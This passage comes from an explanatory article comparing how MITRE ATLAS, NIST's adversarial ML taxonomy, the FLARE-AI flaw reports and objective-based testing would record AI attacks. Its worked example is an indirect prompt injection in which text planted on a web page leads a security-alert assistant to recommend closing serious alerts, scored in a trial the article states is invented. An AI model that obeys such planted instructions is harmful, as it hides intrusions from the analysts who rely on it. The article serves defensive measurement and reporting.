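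NIST has also moved closer to Willison's distinction between jailbreaks and injections. The 2025 edition uses "direct prompting attacks" for both when they come from the system's main user, and reserves "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's instructions are combined with more trusted ones. However, both terms share the identifier NISTAML.018, which the index lists as "Prompt Injection".

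The 2025 edition introduced the identifiers. Vassilev, one of its authors, said in a presentation on it that the index would let people refer to specific attacks and mitigations and help companies build products that check compliance. An analyst could also label incidents with the identifiers, but they cover only part of many incidents because the edition leaves attacks that resemble conventional intrusions to other taxonomies. A login with a stolen password, for example, would still need an ATT&CK code.

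The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents, which describes research on agent security as still at an early stage. NIST (2026) describes the new draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and ways to mitigate them, with a separate index for those attacks. The index should make it easier to refer to an attack on an agent without treating it as just another prompt injection.

### Flaw reports

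A flaw report describes a problem in a particular system so that someone can deal with it. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposed a process for reporting flaws in machine learning models, including a counterpart to the CVE list called Common Flaws and Exposures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) called for standard report templates and a central service to distribute reports. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

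Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, built a system of this kind after comparing 12 existing ones and consulting 49 experts. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw does not have to involve an attacker or have harmed anyone yet, so the student's jailbreak counts.

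Developers told the researchers that they need more than a model's name to fix a problem. They also need to know the version, the reporter's location (because laws vary) and how the reporter accessed the model, since the same model may be available through a website, a programming interface and another company's product. Most existing forms either collected only the model's name or left the reporter to add the rest as free text. An ATLAS technique entry contains none of this because it doesn't describe a particular system.

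In FLARE-AI, the reporter also states whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. FLARE-AI turns the answers into a machine-readable report that the reporter can send to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once. MITRE, the CERT Coordination Center and other organisations helped shape FLARE-AI.

MITRE already collects far more information than its technique entries contain. Its ATLAS reporting form had 53 fields, the most among the 12 systems, and 15 of them were required. OpenAI's form for reporting security flaws had seven fields. FLARE-AI requires six answers and has up to 30 fields, depending on the case. A longer form gives the recipient more information, but fewer people will finish it.

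### One misled assistant, described three ways

We can compare these approaches on a single attack against the security-alert assistant. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend running the test first without the planted text and then repeatedly with it, but they give no results, so the trial numbers here are invented. A tester gives the assistant the same serious alert 200 times. In half the runs the assistant also reads an ordinary web page, and in the other half a page with planted instructions to treat the alert as a false alarm. The tester counts how often the assistant recommends closing the alert.

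| Invented trial | Runs | Recommendations to close | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary page | 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Page with planted text | 100 | 18 | 18% | 11.7% to 26.7% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of runs and $z$ is 1.96:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

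If testers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. The assistant seldom made this mistake in the runs with an ordinary page, so the planted text probably caused most of the 18 failures. The interval applies only to this text, this alert and this version of the assistant.

Here is the same attack in each form, using ATLAS technique names and the 2025 NIST identifiers:

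| | ATLAS mapping | NIST classification | Objective-based finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect), under Execution | Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015), during deployment | Instructions on a web page that the assistant retrieves |
| Attacker's aim | Evade AI Model, under Defense Evasion | Integrity violation, with misaligned outputs (NISTAML.027) | Stop a serious alert from reaching an analyst |
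| Attacker's position | No direct access to the model | Controls an outside resource; black-box knowledge | Outsider with no login who can publish a web page |
| Reliability | Not part of the mapping | Not part of the classification | 18 of 100 runs, against 1 of 100 without the planted text |

The ATLAS mapping is most useful to an analyst at another company, who can search for the same techniques, look up countermeasures and check whether any internal tools read outside web pages. Defense Evasion fits better here than it did for the jailbreak, because this intruder got past AI-enabled security software. The analyst could also add ATT&CK codes for the intrusion that the assistant dismissed. But the mapping would be the same if the planted text worked in 90% of runs, or if the assistant had no influence over which alerts people saw.

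A developer reproducing the attack would learn more from the NIST classification, because it specifies how much access and knowledge to give the simulated attacker. The stated goal also matters, because NISTAML.015 appears in the index under availability, integrity and privacy. The identifier alone would not show whether the attack suppressed an alert or leaked a file. The classification omits the success rate and the conventional intrusion.

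The objective-based finding would be most useful to the head of the security team. If intruders used this text against this assistant, the assistant would recommend closing between one in nine and one in four alerts. That is a good reason to stop outside web pages from influencing its recommendations. However, the finding has no standard identifier, so an analyst elsewhere would have to search for its wording and might miss it.

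The 18% also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. Suppose analysts review the 18 recommendations to close an alert and reject 12. All 18 still count under the paper's failure criteria, because the assistant recommended closure despite evidence of an attack. But the paper's stated objective concerns what happens to the alert, and only six alerts were wrongly closed, which gives 6%. Both rates are defensible, so a report has to specify which failure it measured.

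### Objectives that differ and rates that expire

Suppose two companies buy the same assistant. One lets it close alerts by itself, and the other uses it only to draft notes that nobody relies on when deciding what to escalate. The same planted text affects the model in the same way at both companies, but the result is a confirmed penetration at the first and a behavioural susceptibility at the second.

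That difference is useful within each company, but it makes comparisons between companies difficult. An industry-wide count of "penetrations" would partly reflect how much authority companies give their assistants and how strictly they write their objectives. A company could improve its results by choosing an objective that is easy to meet, much as a vendor can improve its ATT&CK coverage with a weak detection rule. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives depend on context and involve value judgements.

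Success rates have a different weakness in that they go out of date. According to the paper, a test result may become stale after a change to the model, prompts, retrieved documents or tools. If the vendor updates the model and the same planted text now works in 2 runs out of 100, the old 18% describes only the earlier model, though the technique label would not need to change.

Frequent retesting is the obvious answer, and NIST favours a similar approach to security in general. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that it said supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. But retesting takes many runs. If the true rate is near 18%, measuring it to within three percentage points takes about 630 runs, and a company may have dozens of objectives to test against many attacks.

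Even up-to-date success rates may not be comparable. Hamin and co-authors write that published results on attacks and defences are "routinely incomparable" because researchers use different assumptions and methods. Changing the attacker alone can change the rate greatly, as Anthropic's tests with two versions of Shade showed.

There is no better evidence that any of the alternatives reduces successful attacks than there is for the matrix. The paper on penetration testing works through a hypothetical case and doesn't measure whether its method makes companies safer. Longpre and colleagues had security researchers try early versions of FLARE-AI on real flaws, but left its effect on reporting rates and response times to future research.

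### Attaching a rate to a technique label

An analyst doesn't have to choose between a technique label and a success rate. A combined record could keep the ATLAS label and add the details of one test or incident. For the invented trial, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect), with the ATLAS release number |
| Target | The versions of the assistant, model and system prompt; the tools it could use |
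| Attacker | Outsider who can publish web pages; used one fixed text |
| Objective violated | Serious alerts must reach an analyst |
| What counted as a failure | The assistant recommended closing the alert |
| Attempts and successes | 18 of 100 with planted text; 1 of 100 without |
| Evidence | Controlled test, with its date |

This format would address much of the complaint about missing rates. An analyst could search by technique and check whether the target resembled their own system. A company choosing an assistant could see how a particular version performed, and a tester could repeat the trial after an update. Keeping the raw counts would let readers calculate the interval and notice when a rate rests on only a few runs.

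The objective would still be hard to search for, because every company would word it differently. An analyst could choose "integrity" from NIST's four goals and write the company's own objective beside it. Other companies could then search for integrity violations without having to share that objective. Chang and colleagues wrote another framework to address the gaps in ATLAS and the NIST taxonomy, but a record that borrows from those two would give analysts fewer new terms to learn.

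Many incidents have no measurable success rate, which is the main difficulty with this approach. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of publicly disclosed failures of AI agents, warns that its data can't be used to calculate attack success rates because public disclosures don't give the total number of attempts. A company may discover one email that fooled its assistant without knowing how many similar emails failed or how many other companies received the same one. The record should list the number of attempts as unknown, because entering one success in one attempt would give every reported incident an apparent success rate of 100%.

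The combined record would also contain inconsistent technique labels. Readers would do better to compare only trials that used the same attack and the same measure of failure than to average all the rates under a label.

A published record that names a product version and shows that one attack works 18% of the time could also help an attacker choose a target. The registry leaves out new attack texts for a similar reason, though by its own account its precautions don't remove the risk. A tester could send the full record to the developer and publish the version and rate after the developer has had time to respond.

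ATLAS case studies would be a sensible home for these records, but organisations have not agreed on a common format. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists evidence collection and the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses for AI.)

A combined record would also need to be short enough to complete. MITRE's form is already long, and an analyst may know only which product was involved and roughly what the attacker did during an incident. FLARE-AI's approach would suit this situation because it requires a few answers and adds questions only where they apply. The analyst could file the technique and the product on the first day, and a tester could add the attempts and successes later.
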